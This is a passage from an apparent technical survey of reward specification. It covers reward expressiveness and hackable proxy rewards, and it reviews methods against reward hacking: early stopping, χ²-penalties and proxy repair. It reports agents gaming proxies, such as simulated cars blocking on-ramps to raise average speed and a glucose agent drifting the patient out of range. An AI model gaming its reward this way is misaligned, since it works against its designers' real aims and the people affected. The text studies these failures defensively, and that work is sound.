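The exceptions are trivial, such as a target that every policy meets. Skalse and Abate's condition for MaxMin does not cover one of them. If one reward is double the other, the smaller of their two values ranks policies the same way as either reward alone.

A designer can approximate a strict priority by giving the more important goal a larger weight. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on training AI agents that search for information before they answer, adds a quarter of a retrieval score to the score for the answer. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always outranks one that scores 0. But when answers are partly correct, a worse one can outrank a better one. An answer that scores 0.5 after perfect retrieval gets a total of 0.75, while one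 that scores 0.6 with no retrieval progress gets 0.6.

### Avoiding risk

An ordinary agent maximises its average return, so it prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, but a cautious designer may prefer the 5. Economists model this caution with a concave utility function, in which each further unit of return adds less utility. With the square root, for example, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24, while the gamble averages 1.66. The designer would like to build this function into the reward, so that the new return of every trajectory is the square root of the old one.

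Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor is at least ½, changing a Markov reward cannot change which gambles an agent takes without also changing the ranking of trajectories. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories alike, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so an agent that maximises either return takes the same gambles.

A small case shows why. Suppose steps can be worth 0, 1 or 2, and the discount factor is ½. One step worth 2 followed by zeros for ever returns 2, and so does an endless run of steps worth 1. A new reward that ranks trajectories alike must also give these two the same return. If the new rewards for the three kinds of step are x₀, x₁ and x₂, then

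x₂ + x₀ = 2x₁.

The new rewards are evenly spaced, like the old ones, which rules out a concave function. The full proof shows that sequences can mix any two kinds of step in any proportion, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1.

The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. If each run leads to a single payoff at the end, the designer can use the square root of that payoff as the reward. Skalse and Abate reply that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

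Adding memory to the state is a more general remedy. If the state includes the time and the discounted total so far, an undiscounted reward can equal the increase in utility at each step. A cautious designer can therefore keep a single reward, but the state becomes much larger. This option is not available to the owner with two colleagues.

### What the agent could do

The owner of a delivery robot may want it to always be able to return to its charging station, without caring how often it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary. A modal reward can depend on the current state, the action and the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. The reward can therefore depend on whether the robot has a way back from the room it is in.

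In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express a modal task. For example, a robot's owner can work out which rooms would trap it and penalize entering them. The same penalties would be wrong in another building with a one-way door in a different place. Skalse and Abate show that no ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the transition function makes no real difference to the task.

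Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, and they are more about how well a reward transfers than what it can express. Transfer matters to a designer who trains a robot in simulation. If the simulation underestimates the risk of falling, a robot that has learned to stay out of rooms from which it could quickly reach a staircase is better protected than one that has learned only not to fall.

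Skalse and Abate also outline a learning method. While learning its main task, the robot estimates how well it could perform another task, such as returning to the station from each room. It then multiplies its main reward by a quantity that drops to 0 where return is impossible. They leave building and testing the method to others.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settle the question for all 289 ordered pairs of the seventeen. Six of the formalisms form a ladder, in which each can express everything above it in the table and more:

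| Formalism | What the designer supplies | A task it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A number for each transition, and a discount factor | Serve a different drink in the afternoon |
| Reward machine | A memory with finitely many settings, and a Markov reward for each change of setting | Serve a cup eventually, however late |
| Function of trajectories | A number for each whole trajectory; policies rank by the average | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more |
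| Function of visit counts | A number for each possible set of visit counts | Give one reward strict priority over another that varies independently |
| Ordering of trajectory distributions | A ranking of the probability distributions that policies produce over trajectories | Behave well in a state the agent never reaches |
| Policy ordering | A ranking of all policies | None |

Discounting limits what a reward machine can express. Suppose the task is to serve a cup of coffee eventually. A policy that serves one with probability 0.001 at each step is certain to succeed, while a policy that serves one with probability 0 never will. All positive probabilities are therefore equally good, and all are better than 0. A reward machine's discounted value changes gradually with the policy, so it cannot jump as soon as the probability rises above 0.

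A vector reward gives several numbers at each step, and which row it belongs to can depend on how the designer combines them. Suppose the machine with two colleagues tosses a coin on its first day to choose a drink, then serves that drink forever. Each colleague's average return is 1, so the smaller average is 1. But in every run one colleague gets nothing, so the average of the smaller return is 0. Combining the averages gives a function of visit counts, while combining the returns within each run gives a function of trajectories.

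Vector rewards can match every function of visit counts only if the designer may use a separate reward for every transition. With 20 states and three actions, the designer could need 1,200 rewards.

Many practical formalisms cannot be ranked by how much they can express. In linear temporal logic, the designer writes a formula that each trajectory either satisfies or breaks. A formula can express "serve a cup eventually", but because it gives only two grades, it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment. A limit-average reward, which scores the long-run average per step, ignores differences that appear only early on. Subramani and colleagues list five formalisms, including these two and reward machines, each of which can express a task that the other four cannot.

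Subramani and colleagues measure a formalism's expressiveness by which rankings of policies it can represent, so policy orderings can by definition express every objective. However, the designer has to supply the entire ranking, so the message is as long as the objective itself.

Some of the other results also rely on generous definitions. A single reward combined with an arbitrary function of the return can match any function of trajectories. The proof uses rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so that the function can identify the trajectory from its return. No computer stores numbers precisely enough for this. The comparison also covers only policies that ignore history. Once policies can use history, visit counts no longer capture everything a reward machine can express, because two policies can have the same visit counts but earn different amounts from the reward machine.

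Subramani and colleagues ask whether we need anything more expressive than functions of trajectories. In an environment with finitely many possible trajectories, any ranking of trajectory distributions that such a function cannot produce violates one of two classical axioms, continuity or independence. Someone who accepts both axioms therefore doesn't need the formalisms in the lower rows of the table. The preferences of the owner with two colleagues violate independence, because always-coffee and always-tea are equally bad but a coin toss between them is better than either. Someone who wants to give both colleagues a fair chance may be happy to reject the axiom here.

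### What the extra expressiveness costs

Subramani and colleagues suspect that no method can optimise the most expressive formalisms in general, although they do not study the question. Less ambitious ones are within reach. Skalse and Abate point out that if the rule for combining values is smooth, an agent can improve its policy by following the slope of the combined value. MaxMin is not smooth, but a weighted average that favours the smaller values approximates it:

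J_soft = Σ Jᵢe^(−αJᵢ) / Σ e^(−αJᵢ).

With α = 1, the coin-tossing machine scores 1 and the always-coffee machine scores 0.24. With α = 5, the always-coffee machine scores about 0.0001, close to its true MaxMin value of 0.

A designer who does not want to fix a rule for trading off objectives in advance can ask for the Pareto front, the set of policies where none can be improved on one objective without making it worse on another. Finding the whole front takes a lot of computation and is practical only for very few objectives, according to *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026). Accounting for risk can also take a lot of computation. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) studies rewards that multiply from step to step, which suit one standard measure of risk. Several of its bounds on computing time become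 polynomial only if one of two conjectures in number theory holds.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity axiom and add one they call Safety First, which describes an outcome so bad that any gamble with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe gamble. No single reward can express such preferences, but two numbers can if one has strict priority over the other. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe, and uses expected reward only to choose among equally safe options. They show that the optimal policies under this strict priority keep many useful properties of the single-reward case, unlike policies under a constraint on an average.

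However, following the axiom requires extreme caution. A coffee robot that followed it would give up any amount of coffee to reduce the chance of a fire by one in a billion. If nearly every action changed that risk slightly, the second number would hardly ever affect the robot's choices.

A richer formalism also makes it harder to learn the objective from people. Most methods for learning rewards from human judgements or behaviour fit a single Markov reward to the data. If the people had MaxMin in mind, these methods would still return a Markov reward, which would rank some policies wrongly.

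### Whether a single reward is enough

The best-known defence of the single reward, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), proposes that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social skill and other parts of intelligence. For example, an agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help it and eventually found a company. The paper's main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It mastered openings, tactics and endgames together, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems and struggled to combine.

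Silver and colleagues add that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not contradict this, because Silver and colleagues let the environment that produces the reward depend on the whole history. Silver and colleagues also argue for studying the general problem of maximising reward, because solving it would cover special cases such as multiple objectives.

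Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a method that handles vector rewards also handles single rewards, since a single reward is a vector with one entry, but that the reverse is not true. They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation. But when the designer's priorities change, an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once, while an agent that has seen only their total has no basis for doing so.

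They also argue that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs, where the Pareto front curves inwards. This is a problem for an agent restricted to deterministic policies. If an agent can randomise, the attainable combinations of values form a polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, so every best trade-off is optimal for some set of weights, though it may tie with others, as the coin-tossing policy did.

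*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* also argues from biology. Animals have many drives, and the value of food relative to water changes with hunger and thirst. The paper accepts that a single reward can handle this, because the state can include hunger and thirst. It argues that the difficulty comes from drives that set a limit. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death to at most 5%, and foraging all day carries a risk of 10%. If resting is safe, foraging on a random half of days lowers the risk to exactly 5%. The best policy therefore mixes a forbidden option with a safe one, which violates independence, and no single reward makes that mixture the only best policy.

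The two sides are largely answering different questions. Silver and colleagues want to explain where abilities come from, and suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. If they are right, an agent's intelligence is little evidence that its reward conveys what the designer wants. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

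Their alternative is for the agent to prepare policies for many possible trade-offs and select the one that best fits its current priorities. An overseer, either a person or an AI system, then reviews the results, and the priorities can change in response. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, so it recognises that it is unsure and calls a person or shuts down. It can do this only because one of its objectives already covers animals.

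## Whether a simplified proxy can be safe to optimise

Even when a single reward could express everything the designer wants, the designer may be unable to write it out in full. They might settle for a simpler reward that drops some terms or treats similar outcomes as equal, hoping it will at least never steer the agent the wrong way. Skalse and colleagues prove that a simpler reward cannot guarantee this for agents that can choose actions at random.

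### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order, so that there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when the designer prefers one of them, but a policy that does better on the proxy never does worse on the true reward.

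Some unhackable pairs are of little interest. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so it never reverses another reward's ranking of two policies, but it gives the agent no guidance. Equivalent rewards put all policies in the same order, so an equivalent proxy has to convey the designer's entire ranking. A useful simplification would lie between these extremes.

Such simplifications exist for a household robot that follows a fixed plan for cleaning some of three rooms, and earns the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans:

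| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

A proxy that ignores the kitchen is safe here, but one that also ignores the bedroom is unsafe, because those two rooms together matter more than the attic. A proxy that counts rooms is safe unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined.

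### Why a lottery reverses the ranking

These safe cases disappear once outcomes can be uncertain. Suppose a drinks machine can serve nothing, instant coffee or fresh coffee. These are worth 0, 1 and 3 to its owner, but the proxy counts only the number of cups served.

| Outcome | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Instant coffee | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh coffee | 3 | 1 |
| Even lottery between nothing and fresh coffee | 1.5 | 0.5 |

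The proxy does not reverse the order of any two of the three sure outcomes, but it does reverse the order of instant coffee and the lottery. A machine that switched from the lottery to instant coffee would double its proxy score, while the true value of the result fell by a third. This happens because the ranking of lotteries depends on how much better fresh coffee is than instant, and counting cups does not preserve that difference.

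The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a policy and all others with close enough action probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must be equivalent. The set of all policies contains an open set in every environment.

For example, a machine that serves instant coffee 40% of the time, fresh coffee 40% of the time and nothing otherwise has a true value of 1.6 and a proxy value of 0.8. If it instead serves instant coffee 42% of the time and fresh coffee 39%, the proxy value rises to 0.81 but the true value falls to 1.59.

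A step like this is available in general because value is linear in the visit counts. For a given reward, all the policies with the same value as a starting policy lie on a flat surface through it, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. Another reward gives another flat surface through the same point. If the two surfaces cross, the policies in a wedge between them are better by one reward and worse by the other. The wedge extends right up to the starting policy, so every open set around that policy contains part of the wedge.

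The surfaces form a wedge unless they coincide and have the same better side. If they do, the two rewards rank all policies the same way, because linearity makes each reward's surfaces through other points parallel to the one through this point.

The proof also has to show that small changes to a policy can move its visit counts in every direction the environment allows. This is not obvious, because mixing action probabilities differs from mixing whole policies. In a hallway, a robot that tosses one coin and then keeps going left or right soon reaches an end, while one that tosses a coin at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues show that changing the action probabilities is still enough if the policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

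Considering only good policies does not make a simplified proxy safe, because the theorem also applies to policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy value and to nearly deterministic policies. For example, a machine that serves fresh coffee 99.5% of the time and nothing otherwise has a proxy value of 0.995 and a true value of 2.985. The proxy ranks it below a machine that always serves instant coffee, even though that machine's true value is only 1.

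Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is hackable if the true reward covers a household's values in general, because the narrow reward simplifies the true one. They recommend treating learned rewards as a way to train a policy in a safe setting, and checking the policy itself before deployment.

### Finite sets of policies

The theorem does not apply when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy then exists for any true reward. Their argument gradually changes the true reward into its opposite, which eventually reverses every strict preference. Because values change continuously, two policies must tie before they swap places. At the first tie, the changed reward gives equal value to at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently,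 but it has not yet reversed the order of any pair.

The cup counter is a proxy of this kind. Lowering the reward for fresh coffee from 3 to 1 makes it equal to the reward for instant coffee, and lowering it any further would put fresh coffee below instant.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the theorem needs, which is that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. Suppose the machine can only serve nothing, serve fresh coffee, or toss a coin between the two. Under any reward, the value of the coin-tossing policy is halfway between the other two values. Every reward therefore ranks the three policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as equals, and a tie between any two makes all three equal and the reward trivial. The same happens with any list of only two policies. The correction is minor, since most realistic lists include policies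 that differ in more than one way.

A stricter requirement is that the proxy may tie policies the intended reward ranks differently, but must preserve every existing tie. Skalse and colleagues show that some rewards have no non-trivial simplification of this kind, even when only deterministic policies are considered. These are mainly rewards that already tie many different policies.

The positive result is hard to use. It shows that a safe proxy exists, but the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer cannot write down. A small change to the resulting proxy could also reverse its ranking. If the cup counter deducted anything for the extra time that fresh coffee takes, it would rank instant coffee higher. The result also applies only to the finite list, and many agents go outside that list because they try actions at random while they learn.

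### Wrong world models

An agent can have the right reward but a wrong model of how its environment responds to its actions. Many agents plan or train inside such a model, called a world model. Suppose the fresh-coffee mechanism jams half the time in a simulator but four times in five in reality. Trying to make fresh coffee is then worth 1.5 on average in the simulator and 0.6 in reality, while instant coffee is worth 1 in both. The agent learns to make fresh coffee, although its owner would be better off with instant.

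*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two world models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. It then proves that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, any two non-trivial world models are exploitable unless they both give the policies the same ranking. This is the counterpart of the theorem about rewards.

The earlier proof does not apply here, because the same policy has different visit counts in different world models. The new proof compares the gradients of a policy's value in the two models, meaning the directions in which small changes to the policy raise its value fastest. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change there can raise the value in one model and lower it in the other. If they always point the same way, the two models give the same ranking of policies. This last step uses the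 fact that value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all policies. The argument also works for two rewards in one environment, which gives another proof of the theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

World models have no matching guarantee for finite lists of policies. The paper's counterexample uses three policies: one earns the reward at every step, one at some steps and one never. All world models rank these policies in the same order, so no two models are both unexploitable and different. The failure is harmless here because any model would lead the agent to the right policy. Which conditions would give a guarantee remains an open question.

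A more practical result limits the size of a reversal. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model misjudges the value of any policy by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

Therefore, if one policy's value is more than B above another's in the model, the second policy's value cannot be more than B above the first's in reality. For δ = 0.001, B is about 0.09 at a horizon of 10, or about 1% of the highest possible value of 10. At a horizon of 100, B is about 9, or about 9% of the highest possible value of 100.

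### Whether the definition is too strict

Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to come across it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. For example, a dish-washing reward gives a low score to a robot that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but a robot is unlikely to discover that behaviour while learning to wash up. The researchers suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them.

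Another complaint is that hackability does not show whether the agent does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing what happens when an agent is deployed with what would happen if it were not. By this standard, a machine that always serves instant coffee is beneficial if the owner would otherwise get nothing.

An outcome below this baseline is harmful but may not be catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. Marklund and colleagues therefore measure how far an outcome falls from the baseline towards the value of a world unrelated to the designer's preferences. In the building game Minecraft, such a world would be a map of random blocks in place of a player's city. This map is much worse than the city, but better than one built by an agent trying to displease the player.

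### Stopping before the true reward falls

The reversed pairs matter only if training leads the agent from the better policy to the worse one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of visit counts to explain when this happens. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the cup counter does deduct 0.1 for the time a fresh cup takes, so that nothing, instant coffee and fresh coffee earn 0, 1 and 0.9. The machine starts by choosing among them at random, and always changes its policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

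| Stage | Nothing | Instant | Fresh | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| The machine stops skipping cups | 0% | 53% | 47% | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| End of training | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

At first, serving more coffee raises both the proxy and the true value. Once the machine never skips a cup, it can raise the proxy only by replacing fresh coffee with instant, which lowers the true value.

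Karwowski and colleagues measure how much two rewards differ by the angle between them, after removing the parts that do not affect how policies are ranked. In this example the angle is about 46 degrees. When the angle is below 90 degrees and training on the proxy starts from a policy that tries every action, the true reward rises at first. Training changes direction each time it reaches a limit on what policies can do, and the true reward may then start to fall.

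This picture leads to a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. A step at an angle φ to the proxy lowers some reward within θ of the proxy whenever φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The proxy's gain per unit of distance in visit counts is proportional to cos φ, so the agent should stop when this gain falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. In the coffee example, the gain drops to 9% of that rate as soon as the machine stops skipping cups, so training stops there for any θ above about 5 degrees, with a true value of 1.95.

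Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without it, the true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented all of these drops, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The losses arise because the rule stops as soon as any reward within θ would fall, even if most would still rise. The rule also depends on θ, and if the true reward lies outside that angle, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule. People do not choose proxies at random, so the 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often the proxies they write would fail.

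A designer who can occasionally measure the true reward may not need to know the angle between it and the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies two methods that apply a proxy when a language model answers, without retraining it. For both, the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy is optimised harder. If the true reward rises and then starts to fall, further optimisation will not raise it again, so the designer may be able to stop there.

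### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace unhackability with a weaker standard. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in behaviour they can picture, such as ordinary human driving. The authors therefore require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that a chosen reference policy visits, though the two rewards may disagree completely elsewhere. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

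If the random machine is the reference in the coffee example, the correlation is 0.69, and always serving instant coffee counts as hacking because its true value of 1 is below the reference's 1.33. In a traffic simulator from the paper, average speed correlates with short commutes under normal driving. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

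Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for long, so an agent that stayed closer to their behaviour would not have found this strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues make the idea precise with a lower bound. Write Δ for the gain in true value over the reference policy and Δ̃ for the gain in proxy value, each divided by the standard deviation of its reward under the reference policy. Then

Δ ≥ (1/r) · [Δ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

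Here χ² measures how far the policy's visit counts are from the reference policy's, and it rises steeply when the policy often visits states that the reference rarely does. The bound does not cover states that the reference never visits. For the machine that has just stopped skipping cups, the bound guarantees a true value of at least 1.69, and the actual value is 1.95. For the machine that always serves instant coffee, it guarantees only 0.97, which is below the reference policy's value.

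The resulting training method maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, usually based on KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of actions in each state. This comparison can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

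Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Environment (traffic and glucose in thousands) | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
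| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every case, but adding the χ² penalty made training do better than the reference each time. With the penalty, training achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave for glucose, but only 11% for the pandemic. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage caused by lockdowns, and staying close to the reference policy does not reveal it.

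These results also overstate how well the methods work, because the table uses the best penalty strength for each one, and finding it requires the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a designer could not do this in practice. They instead train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter guarantee, which equals the true value of 1.95 for the machine that never skips a cup.

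In experiments, Liu and colleagues trained policies that had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original χ² penalty. They also found that the original method's policies sometimes visited states that the reference policy never reaches, because the network that compares the two policies' visit counts had too little training. The designer still has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

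### Repairing the proxy

Early stopping and penalties restrict the agent but leave the proxy's errors in place. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead collect more information about the true reward when the remaining uncertainty starts to matter. In a related approach, the algorithm in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses people's comparisons to correct a proxy.

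The method adds a learned correction g to the proxy, and chooses g by balancing three aims:

1. The corrected reward should agree with people's comparisons.
2. Where the original proxy already ranked a pair of runs correctly, g should stay close to zero on both.
3. Where it ranked them wrongly, g should stay close to zero on the run that people preferred.

Either raising the reward of the preferred run or lowering that of the other would fix a wrong ranking. The third aim favours lowering, because reward hacking usually exploits behaviour that the proxy scores too highly. The weight on the last two aims shrinks over time, so the method can still learn the true reward if the proxy has other kinds of error.

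In the coffee example, the owner would compare the machine that always serves instant coffee with the random one and prefer the random one, so the correction would lower the reward for instant coffee. Once that reward falls below 0.45, the corrected reward ranks the two machines as the owner does. Fresh coffee, at 0.9, now has the highest reward, and a machine trained on the corrected reward reaches the highest true value of 3. Stopping early on the original proxy would have left the true value at 1.95.

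The reference policy does not have to be good, as long as it provides a useful contrast. If comparisons with it are not informative enough, a version of the method can instead compare the two policies that differ most in behaviour among those that may still be optimal. For small environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features, the paper proves that this version learns about as efficiently as an earlier method that uses comparisons alone. The evidence that repair does better comes from the benchmark experiments.

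A reward repaired using people's comparisons of the agent's behaviour is still hackable unless it ranks all policies as the designer does. The comparisons correct errors the agent has already exploited, but a stronger optimiser may find others, and people would then have to compare its behaviour again.

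## When the proxy leaves out things that matter

The pandemic proxy that Laidlaw and colleagues tested had no term for the political damage caused by lockdowns, and keeping the agent close to a reference policy did not make up for the omission. The theorem on hackable rewards shows that such a proxy ranks some policies in the wrong order, but it does not show whether the agent will end up with a worse policy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough makes the designer worse off.

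### Attributes that share a budget

Their model describes the world by L attributes, which are features the designer wants more of. A state s lists the amount of each attribute. The model has four other parts:

- The true utility U(s) is continuous and increases whenever any attribute increases.
- A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C is also continuous and increases with every attribute, so the attributes compete for a shared budget.
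- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ and cannot fall below it.
- The proxy depends on only J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and increases with each of them.

The agent changes the world gradually from a starting state and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest attainable value. The model does not specify the route. Hadfield-Menell interprets the floors as limits from outside the system, such as users changing their behaviour or society regulating the system before things get worse.

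Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a platform that ranks content for its users. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so the true utility is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. If each attribute has a floor of zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20.

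Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designer uses the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality as the proxy. Suppose the platform starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), which is worth 16. If the agent treats the two measured attributes alike, and the two omitted ones alike, it passes through these states:

| Stage | Ad revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
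|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Agent has used the spare budget | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Near the end | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent helps, because the platform has unused budget and too little of the measured attributes. It then passes through the best possible state without stopping, because the proxy keeps rising beyond it. As the proxy rises by its last 0.14, true utility falls by almost 2 units. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility also rose, levelled off and then fell. It eventually dropped below its starting level for every pair of attributes they used as the proxy.

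### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

The first theorem says that if optimisation converges to a state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has settled at a state s* where some omitted attribute k is above its floor. Lowering k by a small amount ε frees some of the budget, because C increases with every attribute. Since C is continuous, the agent can use the freed budget to raise some measured attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state,

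s′ = s* − ε·eₖ + δ·eⱼ,

is possible, where eₖ and eⱼ stand for one unit of each attribute. The proxy does not depend on k, so it loses nothing from the first change and gains from the second. The agent could therefore still improve the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled at the maximum.

In the table, for example, the platform has 1 unit of well-being near the end. Giving up that unit frees enough budget to raise ad revenue from 7 to 7.07. The designer would consider this a terrible trade, but the agent will make it for any gain in the proxy.

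The designer can still end up better off than before after reaching the floors. A platform that started at (1, 1, 1, 1), worth 4, would also end at 14.1.

### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem identifies when the damage can be arbitrarily large. Its condition is that, for every number u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. In this setting, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if the following is true. Take any level of utility u, any continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it measures but omits at least one, and any omitted attribute k. There is then some threshold B such that, if the floor of k is below B, complete optimisation brings true utility down to u or lower.

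The condition requires that changing the world in any one direction eventually gives a result that is either impossible or worse than u, which rules out trades that can go on forever without making the designer much worse off. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example where the condition fails. There are two attributes with x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The agent can trade each unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much to the designer. The true utility reaches 10 if x has a floor of 0 and 110 if the floor is −100, so lowering the floor makes the designer better off.

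When the condition does hold, the loss can be unlimited. For any utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy value. If the floor of the omitted attribute k is low enough, the agent can lower k a little further from that state and raise a measured attribute. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. An agent that optimises the proxy completely will therefore also end up below u.

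Diminishing returns are the typical reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the utility that slightly more of the attribute brings per unit of budget. The condition holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the cost of another unit never drops below some positive amount.

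The platform example cannot show unlimited loss, because its floors are zero. Lowering them would not help, because the square of a negative number is positive, so a very negative attribute would use up budget instead of freeing it. Another of Neth's examples avoids this problem. It has two attributes, x and y, constrained by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The best possible true utility is about 6.64.

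| Floor of y | Final x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 gains the agent less than 0.1 on the proxy but leaves the designer almost 100 worse off. The designer's loss can therefore be unlimited only if some omitted attribute can fall very far. With a floor of 0, a designer who starts at (3, 3), worth 6, still loses, but one who starts at (2, 2), worth 4, ends slightly better off.

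### Protecting the omitted attributes

One remedy is for the designer to fix the attributes the proxy omits at their starting values and give the agent the true utility as a function of the others. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. On the platform, diversity and well-being would each stay at 6, and the agent would raise ad revenue and engagement to 3.74 each. True utility would reach 19.5, slightly below the maximum of 20.

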